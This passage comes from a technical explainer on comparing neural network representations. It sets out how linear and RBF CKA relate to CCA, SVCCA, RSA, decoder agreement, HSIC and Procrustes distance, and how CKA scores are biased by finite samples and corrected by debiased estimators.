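A rotation leaves the variances along the principal directions unchanged, so it does not alter these rates. Kornblith and colleagues extend the point to networks whose random starting weights have no preferred direction. Applying a fixed rotation to the activations of such a network gives the same distribution of training runs, but applying an arbitrary linear transformation does not. This supports a score that ignores rotations but not all linear maps. The argument applies to plain gradient descent but not to optimisers such as Adam, which choose a separate step size for each weight and so depend on the axes.

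Kornblith and colleagues also argue that scale carries information about trained networks. When they plotted CIFAR-10 images on the first two principal components of a layer, networks with different random starts produced similar plots. They also studied Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. These encoders alternate between two kinds of sublayer, and each sublayer multiplies every feature by a separate learned factor. After this multiplication, CKA scores formed a checkerboard pattern, with sublayers of the same kind more alike than sublayers of different kinds. The pattern appeared consistently across networks, but CCA could not show it because the multiplication does not change CCA scores.

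The two sides are partly answering different questions. Invariance to every linear map is useful for studying what the next layer could compute if its weights were free to adapt, while invariance to rotation alone is useful for studying the geometry the network has developed, or what would be easy to learn from it with further training.

A measure that ignores rotations, reflections and the scale of individual features also ignores every other invertible linear transformation, because the singular value decomposition breaks any invertible matrix into a rotation or reflection, then a rescaling of each axis, then another rotation or reflection.

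### Linear CKA as CCA weighted by variance

The eigenvectors of the kernel matrices show exactly how the two measures differ. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the unit eigenvectors and eigenvalues of XXᵀ, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be those of YYᵀ. Each eigenvector has one entry per input, which is the input's position along one principal component, rescaled so that the eigenvector has length 1. For centered data, the corresponding eigenvalue is n − 1 times the variance along that component.

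Writing XXᵀ as the sum of the matrices λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ, and YYᵀ likewise, turns the inner product of the two kernel matrices into a double sum. The trace of uᵢuᵢᵀvⱼvⱼᵀ is (uᵢ·vⱼ)², so

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

If both representations have full column rank, the mean squared correlation in CCA uses the same overlaps without the eigenvalues:

CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p1

CCA weights all components equally, even one with a millionth of the variance of the largest. Linear CKA weights the overlap between two components by the variance of both. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) uses both formulas to study recordings from small samples of neurons.

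Some CCA-based measures were also designed to give small components less influence. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), introduced by Raghu and colleagues, keeps only the largest principal components of each layer, typically enough to explain 99 percent of the variance, before applying CCA. They motivated the first step with a layer A of 50 dimensions and two layers, B and C, of 200. Both B and C contain all of A, but the other 150 dimensions are noise in B and useful in C. CCA gives the same 50 perfect correlations whether A is compared with B or with C. The number of directions kept in the first step can distinguish B from C, provided that the noise has little variance. Even so, the mean correlation over A's 50 directions is 1 in both comparisons.

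Because of the cutoff, SVCCA is invariant to a linear transformation only if the transformation does not change which subspace SVCCA keeps. Raghu and colleagues compared the layers before and after batch normalisation, which rescales each feature separately. The similarity was nearly perfect, but slightly reduced because the rescaling changed which directions made up 99 percent of the variance.

Projection-weighted CCA, from Morcos and colleagues, takes a weighted mean of all the canonical correlations instead of a plain mean. The weight of a canonical direction is the sum of the absolute dot products between that direction and each feature of the first layer, so directions that account for more of the layer's activity get more weight. Swapping the two layers can change the score, because the weights come from only one of them. Rotating the first layer can also change it, because a sum of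 absolute values depends on the axes. Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the dot products and the correlations turns this measure into the R² of a linear regression that predicts the first layer from the second.

Regression, CCA and linear CKA thus use the same overlaps with different weights:

| Measure | Weight on the overlap (uᵢ·vⱼ)² | Changes that do not affect the score |
|---|---|---|
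| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 / p1 | Any invertible linear transformation of X or Y |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | Equal for the components kept, zero for the rest | Invertible linear transformations that leave the kept subspaces the same |
| Regression predicting X from Y | λᵢ / Σλ | Any invertible linear transformation of Y; rotation or overall scaling of X |
| Linear CKA | λᵢμⱼ / √(Σλ² · Σμ²) | Rotation or overall scaling of X or Y |

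The differences between these weights affect how often each measure matches corresponding layers in separately trained networks, which a later section takes up.

### Stretching one feature

Model A from the four-input example has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying the first feature by ten gives a model Y whose columns span the same subspace, so both canonical correlations are 1 and so is the CCA score. Regression gives an R² of 1 in both directions, and projection-weighted CCA is also 1 because it is a weighted average of the canonical correlations. SVCCA with a cutoff at 99 percent of the variance drops Y's second feature, which holds just under 1 percent, but it still gives 1 because the remaining direction has a perfect match in A.

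Linear CKA falls. The nonzero entries of YᵀX are 40 and 4, and their squares add up to 1,616. The norm of XᵀX is √32 = 5.66, as before. YᵀY has entries of 400 and 4, so its norm is 400.02. The score is

CKA = 1,616 / (5.66 × 400.02) = 0.714

If one feature is stretched by a factor t, the score is (t² + 1) / √(2(t⁴ + 1)). Doubling the feature gives 0.857 and tripling it gives 0.781, which is already most of the drop, since no stretch brings the score below 0.707. The score can fall much further if the two models stretch different features. If X's first feature and Y's second feature are each stretched tenfold, the score is 200 / 10,001, or about 0.02, even though an invertible linear map still connects X and Y and CCA is still 1.

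A researcher can also choose a measure between these extremes. Canonical ridge, a form of CCA with a penalty κ on large coefficients, replaces each eigenvalue λ with λ / (λ + κ). With CKA's normalisation, a penalty of zero gives CCA up to a constant that depends on the two widths, and an infinite penalty gives linear CKA. In the tenfold example, a penalty equal to the eigenvalue of an unstretched feature gives a score of 0.950. Williams and colleagues added a similar setting to their distances, which partly equalises the variances before finding the best rotation. Kornblith and colleagues preferred not to add one for exploratory work because it makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

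The dispute has continued in neuroscience, where researchers must choose how flexible a map to allow between a network and a brain. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that the choice between loose and strict maps can matter less than it seems. They considered networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and networks of softplus units, which compute a smooth version of the same function. If a linear map with a shift matches two such networks exactly at two successive layers, then every unit in the earlier layer that contributes meaningfully to the task matches a single unit in the other network, up to scale. For ReLU networks, this is because each unit bends the network's response where its input crosses zero, and no linear map can remove or move that bend.

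At least a fraction m / d of the units must match, where d is the layer's width and m is the smallest number of units that a network of that architecture can use to solve the task. If a hard task needs at least 80 of a layer's 100 units, for example, at least 80 percent of them must match. Exact linear agreement almost never occurs in practice, so Yamins and Nayebi also proved approximate versions of the result.

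Their result does not hold for measures that compare similarity tables. They show this for RSA by replacing one unit with M identical copies and dividing its outgoing weight equally among them. The network computes the same function with the same distinct units, but the similarity table changes. Duplicating units can also change linear CKA scores. One hundred copies of a feature contribute as much to the kernel matrix as one copy stretched tenfold, so replacing model A's first feature with 100 copies again lowers the model's score with the original to 0.714.

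### What the weighting costs

Since each overlap carries the variances of both components, small components hardly count. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, calculated how little. They took a dataset, replaced its positions along one principal component with random noise of the same variance, and compared the result with the original. If the replaced component has eigenvalue λₖ, the score is approximately

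CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²

Suppose one component has 90 percent of the variance and another has 10 percent. If the smaller one is replaced with noise, CKA falls only to 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.988, while CCA would fall to about 0.5. Normalised Bures similarity, which scores the match after the best rotation, would fall to 0.90 because it depends on each component's variance, λₖ, rather than its square. Cloos and colleagues confirmed both approximations on recordings from five experiments with monkeys.

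They also started with random data and adjusted it step by step to raise its similarity to the recordings. In one experiment, monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when CKA was close to its maximum, a linear classifier identified which feature the animal was attending to less accurately from the synthetic data than from the recordings. Optimising for Procrustes similarity captured the smaller components much earlier. In the same dataset, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not vice versa.

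Csiszárik and colleagues found that in artificial networks too, the directions with the most variance were not the ones that mattered most for accuracy. They joined two trained networks through a map limited to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. The joined network was less accurate when they chose the dimensions that best reproduced the second network's activations than when they trained a map of the same size on the task.

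There is also evidence that many small components are unimportant. Morcos and colleagues compared layers during training with their final state and found that many canonical correlations were still changing well after accuracy had levelled off. Directions that settled early stayed stable while the others kept drifting, which suggests that the network did not depend on the drifting ones. Plain CCA gives those directions equal weight, so it makes two networks look less alike than they are in the parts that matter for the task.

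Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions shared by separately trained CIFAR-10 networks were mainly those with the largest eigenvalues. In the layer just before the output, the networks shared about ten of 64 directions, the same as the number of classes. Linear CKA gives most of its weight to these directions, so the score can be high for two such networks whether or not the others agree.

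## What the score means for distances, decoders and statistical dependence

CKA is defined using only kernel matrices, but its score can also be interpreted in terms of distances between inputs, the outputs of simple decoders, and statistical dependence. These interpretations help explain what a score of, say, 0.7 implies about two models, though each holds only under certain conditions.

### Distances between inputs

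Neuroscientists who use RSA usually compare tables of distances rather than tables of dot products. Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that this difference largely disappears once the tables are centered. The squared distance between the embeddings of inputs i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

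The first term is the same all along row i, so subtracting the row means removes it. The second is the same all the way down column j, so subtracting the column means removes that too. Only the last term survives:

HDH = −2HKH

The factor of −2 appears in both models' tables, so it cancels when we take the cosine between them. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of two double-centered tables of squared Euclidean distances.

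Most published RSA scores omit the double-centering, which can change the result substantially. Suppose two models have one feature each. The first embeds three inputs at 1, −1 and 0, and the second embeds them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances for the three pairs are 4, 1 and 1 in the first model and 0, 9 and 9 in the second.

| How the two distance tables are compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Cosine without centering | 0.33 |
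| Pearson correlation of the distances | −1 |
| Cosine after double-centering (linear CKA) | 0 |

The two features are uncorrelated, so linear CKA is 0. The Pearson correlation is −1 because the pair that is farthest apart in one model is closest together in the other. The uncentered cosine is positive because distances are never negative. Williams (2025) gives a similar example in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* and notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can bring the uncentered score below 1/3. He regards this inflation as a reason to center, but leaves open whether researchers should always center.

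Several other common variants of RSA also differ from linear CKA. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the distances. Double-centering unsquared distances leads to a statistic called distance covariance, which Kornblith and colleagues describe as HSIC with a different kernel. Correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two embeddings across their features. It equals half the squared distance between the embeddings after subtracting each one's own mean and scaling each to length 1. Subtracting the mean depends on the axes, so rotating a model's embeddings can change the correlation distances.

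In practice the variants often give similar results. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares activity in many small regions of the human cortex, mainly using correlation distance and a Pearson correlation between tables. Replacing Pearson with Spearman gave nearly the same alignment strength for each region, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99. Using CKA instead gave results that had a correlation of 0.91 with the original ones. CKA scored an object-responsive region on the side of the brain higher and early visual areas lower, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

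The equivalence also lets each field use the other's results. Williams points out that the error bounds Cortes and colleagues proved for centered alignment apply to centered RSA. Diedrichsen et al. (2020) worked out how the errors in estimated distances depend on one another, and such results can also be applied to CKA.

### Agreement between decoders

A linear decoder, or readout, predicts one number for each input by taking a weighted sum of the features. If a linear decoder can extract a property from a network's representation, the next layer can easily use that property. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that CKA measures the average agreement, over many tasks, between linear decoders fitted to two models.

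Let z be a list of n target values, one per input, and let X be centered. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w that maximise

zᵀXw / n − ½ wᵀGw

The first term is large when the decoder's output Xw follows the target. The second is a penalty, and the matrix G determines which weights are expensive. Setting the gradient to zero gives w = G⁻¹Xᵀz / n, so the decoder's output is Sz, where

S = XG⁻¹Xᵀ / n

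The same calculation for Y, with its own penalty matrix, gives an output Tz. The agreement between the two outputs is their dot product, zᵀSTz, which is the sum of (ST)ᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ over all pairs of inputs. Suppose the targets are random, with mean 0 and variance 1, and uncorrelated across inputs. The average of zᵢzⱼ is then 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so only the diagonal of ST contributes, and the average agreement is tr(ST).

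If G is b times the identity matrix, S is the linear kernel matrix K divided by nb, and T is L divided by nb. Dividing the average agreement by the root-mean-square sizes of the two outputs removes these constants and gives

tr(ST) / √(tr(S²) · tr(T²)) = CKA

Other penalties give other measures:

| What the penalty makes expensive | G | Resulting measure |
|---|---|---|
| Large weights | bI | Linear CKA |
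| Large outputs | XᵀX / n | CCA, mean squared correlation (for equal widths) |
| Both | XᵀX / n + λI | GULP, a distance based on ridge regression |

The CCA penalty gives ordinary least squares, which corrects for differences in the features' variances and for correlations between features. The CKA penalty makes neither correction, so each feature's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. Take the earlier example of model A, which has two uncorrelated features of equal variance, and a copy whose first feature is ten times as large. If the target is the sum of A's two features, least squares recovers it perfectly from either model. With the CKA penalty, the decoder for A also outputs equal parts of both features. In the copy, the first feature has ten times the second's covariance with the target, so it gets ten times the weight. The decoder multiplies that weight by a feature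 that is itself ten times as large, so its output contains 100 parts of A's first feature to one part of A's second. The cosine between the two CKA decoders' outputs is 0.714, which is also the linear CKA score of the two models.

Two models can therefore have a low CKA score even if they contain exactly the same linearly decodable information. The score reflects what a decoder would extract if large weights were heavily penalized, and few researchers would choose such a decoder if they wanted accuracy.

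The assumption of uncorrelated targets is also unusual, because most real tasks give similar answers for similar inputs. Under this assumption, two almost identical photographs are as likely to have opposite target values as equal ones. Harvey and colleagues relax it by letting Q be the matrix of average products zᵢzⱼ, so that the average agreement becomes tr(SQT). They suggest drawing the tasks from a Gaussian process, a distribution over random functions with adjustable smoothness. The uncorrelated case is the limit of no smoothness. The resulting score would depend on which tasks the researcher considers likely.

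An average over tasks can also hide disagreement on particular ones. For a target of length 1, the highest and lowest possible agreements are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of ½(ST + TS). Suppose each model has one feature, scaled so that S and T each have a single eigenvalue of 1, and the two features have a correlation of 0.8. Linear CKA is 0.64, but the agreement ranges from 0.72 for the best target to −0.08 for the worst. A negative value means the two decoders' outputs have a negative inner product, even though both decoders were fitted to the same target.

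### What Procrustes distance guarantees

Harvey and colleagues also proved that Procrustes distance, the distance left after the best rotation, limits how far apart the decoders' outputs can be. Let d² be the average squared distance between the outputs Sz and Tz, and let P be the Procrustes distance between the two representations after the normalisation that makes their linear kernel matrices S and T. If S and T both have trace 1, then

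P⁴ / R ≤ d² ≤ (4P² − P⁴) / R

R is the participation ratio of S − T, a measure of how many dimensions the difference between the models occupies. It is the square of the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of S − T, divided by the sum of their squares. The formula uses absolute values because S − T can have negative eigenvalues. R is at least 2 when S and T have equal traces.

A Procrustes distance of 0.1 therefore guarantees a decoding distance of at most 0.141, on a scale that goes up to 1.41. When R is large, a small decoding distance guarantees much less about the Procrustes distance. For example, if two models each have 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and no feature of one is correlated with any feature of the other, then R is 200 and the decoding distance is only 0.141, but the Procrustes distance is at its maximum of 1.41.

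This example also shows that the decoding distance can be small when the CKA score is 0. Each model spreads its variance over 100 directions, and a random target has little overlap with any of them, so both decoders produce outputs close to zero. This is the main reason the outputs are close to each other. CKA differs because it divides by the size of the outputs. Harvey and colleagues present their bound as a formal counterpart to Cloos and colleagues' finding that a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA score in neural recordings. The bound applies to the unnormalised distance, so using it to guarantee a high CKA score also requires knowing how many dimensions each model uses.

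### Statistical dependence

HSIC began as a test of whether two variables are independent, meaning that knowing one gives no information about the other. It compares their joint distribution with the distribution they would have if their values were paired at random. HSIC is the squared distance between the average feature vectors of these two distributions, where the kernels determine the features.

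A kernel is universal if its feature space is rich enough to approximate any continuous function. With a universal kernel, such as the RBF kernel, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. Linear HSIC depends only on covariances, so it can be zero even for two models that are closely related in a nonlinear way.

Suppose x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often in a large sample, and y = x². Then x determines y completely, but their covariance is zero because y is the same for x = 1 and x = −1, so linear CKA is 0. With an RBF kernel of bandwidth 1 on each variable, CKA is 0.26. This is well below 1 even though y is a function of x, so RBF CKA does not measure the share of one model that is predictable from the other.

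The statement about independence applies to the full distribution of inputs. In a finite sample, HSIC is usually above zero even for independent variables. Kornblith and colleagues cite Gretton and colleagues' proof that the estimate converges to the true value at a rate of 1/√n. However, two networks that process the same images are unlikely to have independent embeddings, since both sets depend on the images. Rejecting independence shows only that the two models respond to something in common, which could be as simple as overall brightness.

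Neither HSIC nor CKA estimates mutual information, which measures dependence of every kind. As noted earlier, mutual information is the same for every pair of layers in an invertible network, and a similar problem arises when comparing separate deterministic networks. Suppose we draw one of 1,000 images at random, and each network gives every image a distinct embedding. The embedding in one network then identifies the image, which determines the embedding in the other. The mutual information is therefore log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, for any two such networks. A trained network and a network with random weights would have the same mutual information as two copies of the trained one. It would be lower only if a network gave different images exactly the same embedding.

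### Choosing a kernel and its bandwidth

RBF CKA scores depend on the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.8 times the median distance and tested how often CKA matched corresponding layers of ten networks trained from different random starts. RBF CKA identified the correct layer 80.6 percent of the time at 0.2, 99.1 percent at 0.4 and 99.3 percent at 0.8. Linear CKA also identified it 99.3 percent of the time.

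A small bandwidth σ is useful because it gives more weight to local structure, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes, but an extremely small one makes the score meaningless. As σ approaches zero, the similarity between any two distinct embeddings approaches zero, while each embedding's similarity to itself stays at 1. Both kernel matrices then approach the identity matrix, and the standard CKA formula gives a score close to 1 for any two models.

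At the other extreme, RBF CKA turns into linear CKA. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proved this using the relation between distances and dot products described above. When σ is large, the exponential is close to a straight line:

exp(−d²/2σ²) ≈ 1 − d²/2σ²

Centering removes the constant 1 and makes the table of squared distances proportional to the linear kernel matrix. Normalisation then removes the scale factor, and the remaining difference between the two scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². The proof depends on centering, and Alvarez gives a two-input example in which a gap remains between the uncentered scores at every bandwidth.

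The bandwidth σ at which RBF CKA becomes practically the same as linear CKA depends on the spread of the distances. Alvarez measures σ in units of the median distance and defines the eccentricity ρ of a representation as its largest distance divided by its median distance. For two representations, ρ is the larger of the two values. The difference between RBF and linear CKA is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)², so a bandwidth well above ρ gives practically the linear score. Outliers raise ρ, but in high-dimensional layers the distances tend to be nearly equal, so ρ is close to 1 and even a moderate bandwidth gives a nearly linear result.

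Alvarez tested this by comparing hidden layers within fully connected networks on 12 small datasets. For networks with two hidden layers, the average relative difference between the RBF and linear CKA scores stayed below 10 percent whenever σ was at least the median distance. When σ was a quarter of the median or less, the difference exceeded 20 percent on several classification datasets, and on a DNA dataset it exceeded 70 percent for the wider networks. RBF and linear CKA therefore often agree partly because of the bandwidths researchers choose, so their agreement is weak evidence that nonlinear structure is absent.

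*Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) focuses even more on local structure. It starts from the idea that embeddings often lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Straight-line distances between remote points on such a surface can be misleading, just as two points on adjacent layers of a rolled carpet are close in space but far apart along the carpet. The paper's measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), keeps only each input's similarities to its k nearest neighbours and rescales every row of the kernel matrix to the same total.

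One test compared 1,000 points on a Swiss roll, a spiral sheet, with the corresponding points on an S-shaped sheet. RBF CKA with σ at the median distance gave a low score, while MKA and RBF CKA with a smaller bandwidth detected the correspondence. In another test, 500 points lay on five concentric rings that merged one after another. CKA at the median bandwidth failed to rank the stages by how many rings had merged. MKA ranked them correctly for every value of k tested, while a version of CKA that applied an RBF kernel only to nearest neighbours did so only for small k.

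A measure scores well on these tests if it ignores how a surface bends, which is a choice about what similarity should mean. On the ReSi benchmark of trained networks, MKA had the best average rank for vision models, ordinary RBF CKA was clearly best for language models, and the local measures were about level on graph networks. Some of the theory behind CKA does not apply to MKA. Input i can be among the nearest neighbours of j without j being among those of i, so MKA's table is not symmetric and does not come from a kernel in the strict sense. The connection between HSIC and independence also does not carry over to MKA.

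### Scores for individual inputs

Comparing the kernel matrices row by row shows which inputs the models treat differently, which a single score does not. Row i of the centered K and row i of the centered L both describe input i by its relations to the same n inputs, so we can calculate the cosine cᵢ between them. Relative representations, a method introduced by Luca Moschella and colleagues, use the same principle. They replace an input's embedding with its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, which makes representations from two models directly comparable.

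CKA is a weighted sum of the row cosines:

CKA = Σᵢ cᵢ‖kᵢ‖‖lᵢ‖ / (‖HKH‖ · ‖HLH‖)

Here kᵢ and lᵢ are the two centered rows. In the four-input example used to introduce CKA, all the rows within each model have the same length, and every row cosine is 0.632, the same as the overall score. In real data the lengths vary. If one input lies ten times as far from the mean as another in both models, a linear kernel makes its diagonal entry 100 times as large in each matrix. The product of its two diagonal entries is then 10,000 times as large. A few such inputs can largely determine the score, whereas calculating the row cosines separately gives the other inputs equal weight.

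Researchers can also compare each input's neighbours instead of its whole row. Klabunde and colleagues include two measures of this kind in their benchmark. For the first, researchers list an input's k nearest neighbours in each model and divide the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. The second also depends on the order of the shared neighbours. Both measures give one score per input, and researchers average these scores. Like the row cosines, the scores depend on the sample, because adding inputs can change an input's neighbours even if neither model changes.

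### Distances between models

A distance should satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that the direct route from one point to another is never longer than a detour through a third. Williams and colleagues point out that measures based on CKA do not satisfy it, which is a problem when 1 − CKA is used as a distance to group many models.

The stretched copies of model A show that 1 − CKA can violate the triangle inequality. One copy has its first feature stretched tenfold, and the other has its second feature stretched tenfold. Each has a CKA of 0.714 with A, but their CKA with each other is only 0.02. Each copy is therefore 0.286 from A, and these two distances add up to 0.572, which is less than the 0.98 between the copies. An algorithm that grouped both copies with A because each is close to A would put two models with almost no similarity under CKA in the same group.

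The arccosine of CKA, which is the angle between the two centered kernel matrices, solves this. The angle from A to each copy is 44.4 degrees, and the angle between the copies is 88.9 degrees, which is exactly the sum of the other two angles before rounding.

To prove the inequality in general, treat the centered kernel matrices of three models as vectors of length 1, called x, y and z. Let α be the angle between x and y, and β the angle between y and z. Then x = y cos α + u sin α and z = y cos β + v sin β, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles to y. The dot product of x and z is

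cos α cos β + (u·v) sin α sin β ≥ cos α cos β − sin α sin β = cos(α + β)

because u·v is at least −1. The angle between x and z is therefore no more than α + β. An angle of zero means that CKA is 1, so models that differ only by a rotation or a change of scale count as the same point. Centered kernel distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, as an ordinary distance between matrices.

Williams and colleagues checked how often violations of the triangle inequality occur in practice, using a regularised CCA score and a standard form of RSA rather than CKA. Among 1,128 pairs of brain regions in mice, 17 violated the inequality with the CCA score and 14 with RSA. Among 100,000 randomly chosen pairs of artificial networks, about 10 percent violated it with the CCA score. Replacing the CCA score with its arccosine version changed how a clustering algorithm grouped the brain regions. Taking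 the arccosine never changes how pairs of models rank by similarity, but it matters for methods that add distances or rely on the triangle inequality.

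## Chance scores and limited samples

Researchers calculate CKA from a finite sample, which can make the score too high or too low. With few inputs and many features, ordinary CKA is high even for models that have nothing in common. When researchers can observe only some of the features, as is usual with brain recordings, the score can be far too low even for two identical populations of neurons.

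### Why unrelated wide layers score high

Suppose every entry of X and Y is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true similarity is zero, because no feature of one model correlates with any feature of the other. But in a sample of n inputs, the dot product of a column of X and a column of Y is rarely exactly zero. It is a sum of n products, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is n. Linear CKA adds up these squares over all p1 × p2 pairs of columns. Squares are never negative, so the errors cannot cancel, and their expected total is np1p2.

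The denominator requires the expected squared norm of XᵀX. Each of its p1(p1 − 1) off-diagonal entries has an expected square of n. Each of its p1 diagonal entries is a sum of n squared numbers, with an expected square of n² + 2n. The total is np1(p1 + n + 1), and the same calculation works for Y. Dividing gives

CKA ≈ √(p1p2 / ((p1 + n + 1)(p2 + n + 1)))

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) takes this formula from work by Smilde and colleagues on the RV coefficient. When both models have p features, the formula simplifies to p / (p + n + 1). Centering replaces n with n − 1, which makes almost no difference.

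| Features in each model | Chance score, 1,024 inputs | Chance score, 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 |

With 4,096 random features and 1,024 inputs, the two models' kernel matrices resemble each other because both are close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The dot product of an embedding with itself is about 4,096, while dot products between different embeddings are typically around 64 in size. The diagonal therefore accounts for about 80 percent of the squared norm of K.

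Real activations usually have a lower chance score than random numbers of the same width, because their features are correlated and a few directions hold most of the variance. For normally distributed data, the formula still works if the number of features is replaced by the participation ratio of the covariance eigenvalues, a measure of effective dimension. With 1,024 inputs, a layer with 4,096 features but a participation ratio of 50 has a chance score of about 0.05, rather than the 0.80 given by using the number of features.

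### The average score after shuffling

Researchers can find the chance level for a dataset by shuffling the rows of Y, so that each input's embedding in one model is paired with a random input's embedding in the other. The average score over all possible shuffles has an exact formula.

Let K and L be centered kernel matrices. Shuffling always pairs diagonal entries of K with diagonal entries of L, so the diagonal products add up to tr(K)tr(L)/n on average. Each row of a centered matrix adds up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries add up to −tr(K) in one matrix and −tr(L) in the other. Spread over n(n − 1) positions, their products add up to tr(K)tr(L)/(n(n − 1)) on average. The two parts together give

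average inner product = tr(K)tr(L) / (n − 1)

In the four-input example, the traces are 8 and 12, so the average is 96/3 = 32, which equals the inner product of the original pairing. Of the 24 possible pairings, eight give a CKA of 0.949, eight give 0.632 and eight give 0.316.

Dividing the average by the norms of K and L gives the average CKA score after shuffling:

average shuffled CKA = √(R_K R_L) / (n − 1)

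Here R_K = tr(K)² / ‖K‖² is the participation ratio of the centered kernel matrix K, and R_L is the same quantity for L. In the example, R_K is 2 and R_L is 1.8, which again gives 0.632. The formula holds for any kernel and any distribution of activations. The average chance score therefore depends only on the number of inputs and on how many dimensions each model's sample effectively occupies.

### Debiased HSIC and CKA

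The bias of ordinary HSIC comes from comparing inputs with themselves. In an unlimited population of inputs, HSIC is

E[k(x, x′) l(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, x′) l(x, x″)] + E[k(x, x′)] E[l(x, x′)]

where E means the average over independently drawn inputs x, x′ and x″, and k and l are the two models' kernels. The ordinary estimator replaces each average with a sum over all combinations of inputs in the sample, including those in which x and x′ are the same input. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculate the resulting error. For the first term, it is 1/n times the difference between the average of k(x, x)l(x, x) and the average of k(x, x′)l(x, x′). This error shrinks as n grows, but the first of these averages can be enormous in a wide layer.

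Le Song and colleagues derived an estimator that uses only combinations of different inputs. Let K° and L° be the two kernel matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let **1** be a column of n ones. The estimator is

HSIC = [tr(K°L°) + (**1**ᵀK°**1**)(**1**ᵀL°**1**) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 · **1**ᵀK°L°**1** / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

The first term is the sum of the products of matching off-diagonal entries. The second multiplies the total of K° by the total of L°, and the third multiplies their row sums, input by input. Together, the second and third terms have the effect of centering without reintroducing the diagonal entries. The estimator needs at least four inputs because the product of the two separate averages involves four different inputs.

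In the example, the off-diagonal products add up to 8. Every row of K° adds up to −2 and every row of L° to −3, so the totals are −8 and −12. The expression in square brackets is 8 + 96/6 − 2 × 24/2 = 0, so the debiased HSIC is zero. The same formula applied to each model with itself gives 2.67 and 8. Debiased CKA is the usual ratio of these three values, so it is also 0.

Deleting the diagonals of the centered matrices does not fully correct the score, because centering has already spread the diagonal values into the other entries through the row means. Smilde and colleagues proposed a correction of this kind for the RV coefficient, and in the example it gives 8 / √(16 × 44) = 0.30. The difference from a full correction matters little with hundreds of inputs.

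An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. For the 24 pairings in the example, debiased CKA is 0.866, 0 or −0.866, each in a third of cases. It can be negative because its numerator is no longer a sum of squares. The scores average zero, as they should for random pairings, but a single score from so few inputs is almost useless.

### Estimating CKA in batches

The minibatch method of Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith averages HSIC terms over small batches, so it needs a debiased estimator. The ordinary estimator has the same upward bias in every batch, and averaging more batches does not remove it.

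For two unrelated layers with 512 independent features each and a dataset of 10,000 inputs, ordinary CKA on the whole dataset is about 0.05. Averaging the ordinary HSIC terms over batches of 256 gives 512 / 769, or about 0.67, however many batches the researcher uses. Song's estimator avoids this bias because it is an average over sets of four different inputs, and every such set in the dataset is equally likely to fall into a random batch. Its expected value for one batch is therefore the debiased HSIC of the whole dataset, and the average over batches converges to that value.

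Even with unbiased HSIC terms, the CKA ratio has a small bias. Chun and colleagues show that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N when N independent HSIC estimates are averaged before taking the ratio. Averaging complete CKA scores reduces their random variation but not their bias.

### Shuffled brain data

Studies that compare networks with brains are especially prone to high chance scores, because a scan can have more voxels than the experiment has images. Murphy and colleagues first compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices of 10 to 250,000 features. By the formula above, ordinary CKA should rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Chance scores can approach 1 only if both matrices have many more features than inputs. Debiased CKA stayed near zero for every matrix size.

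They then compared two vision networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with two sets of brain recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. CORnet-S has stages modelled on areas of the visual cortex. One set of recordings came from functional MRI, with three participants and 720 images. The other came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, with 1,854 images.

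Ordinary CKA gave high scores even when random numbers replaced the brain data. With the MEG data, it gave the same scores whether or not the images were in the right order. With the MRI data, the correct order scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one. Debiased CKA was slightly positive for the correctly ordered MRI data and zero for the random, shuffled and MEG data. Murphy and colleagues tried only one way of cleaning the MEG recordings and expect that others would improve the signal, so the zero score doesn't rule out a similarity between the networks and the brain.

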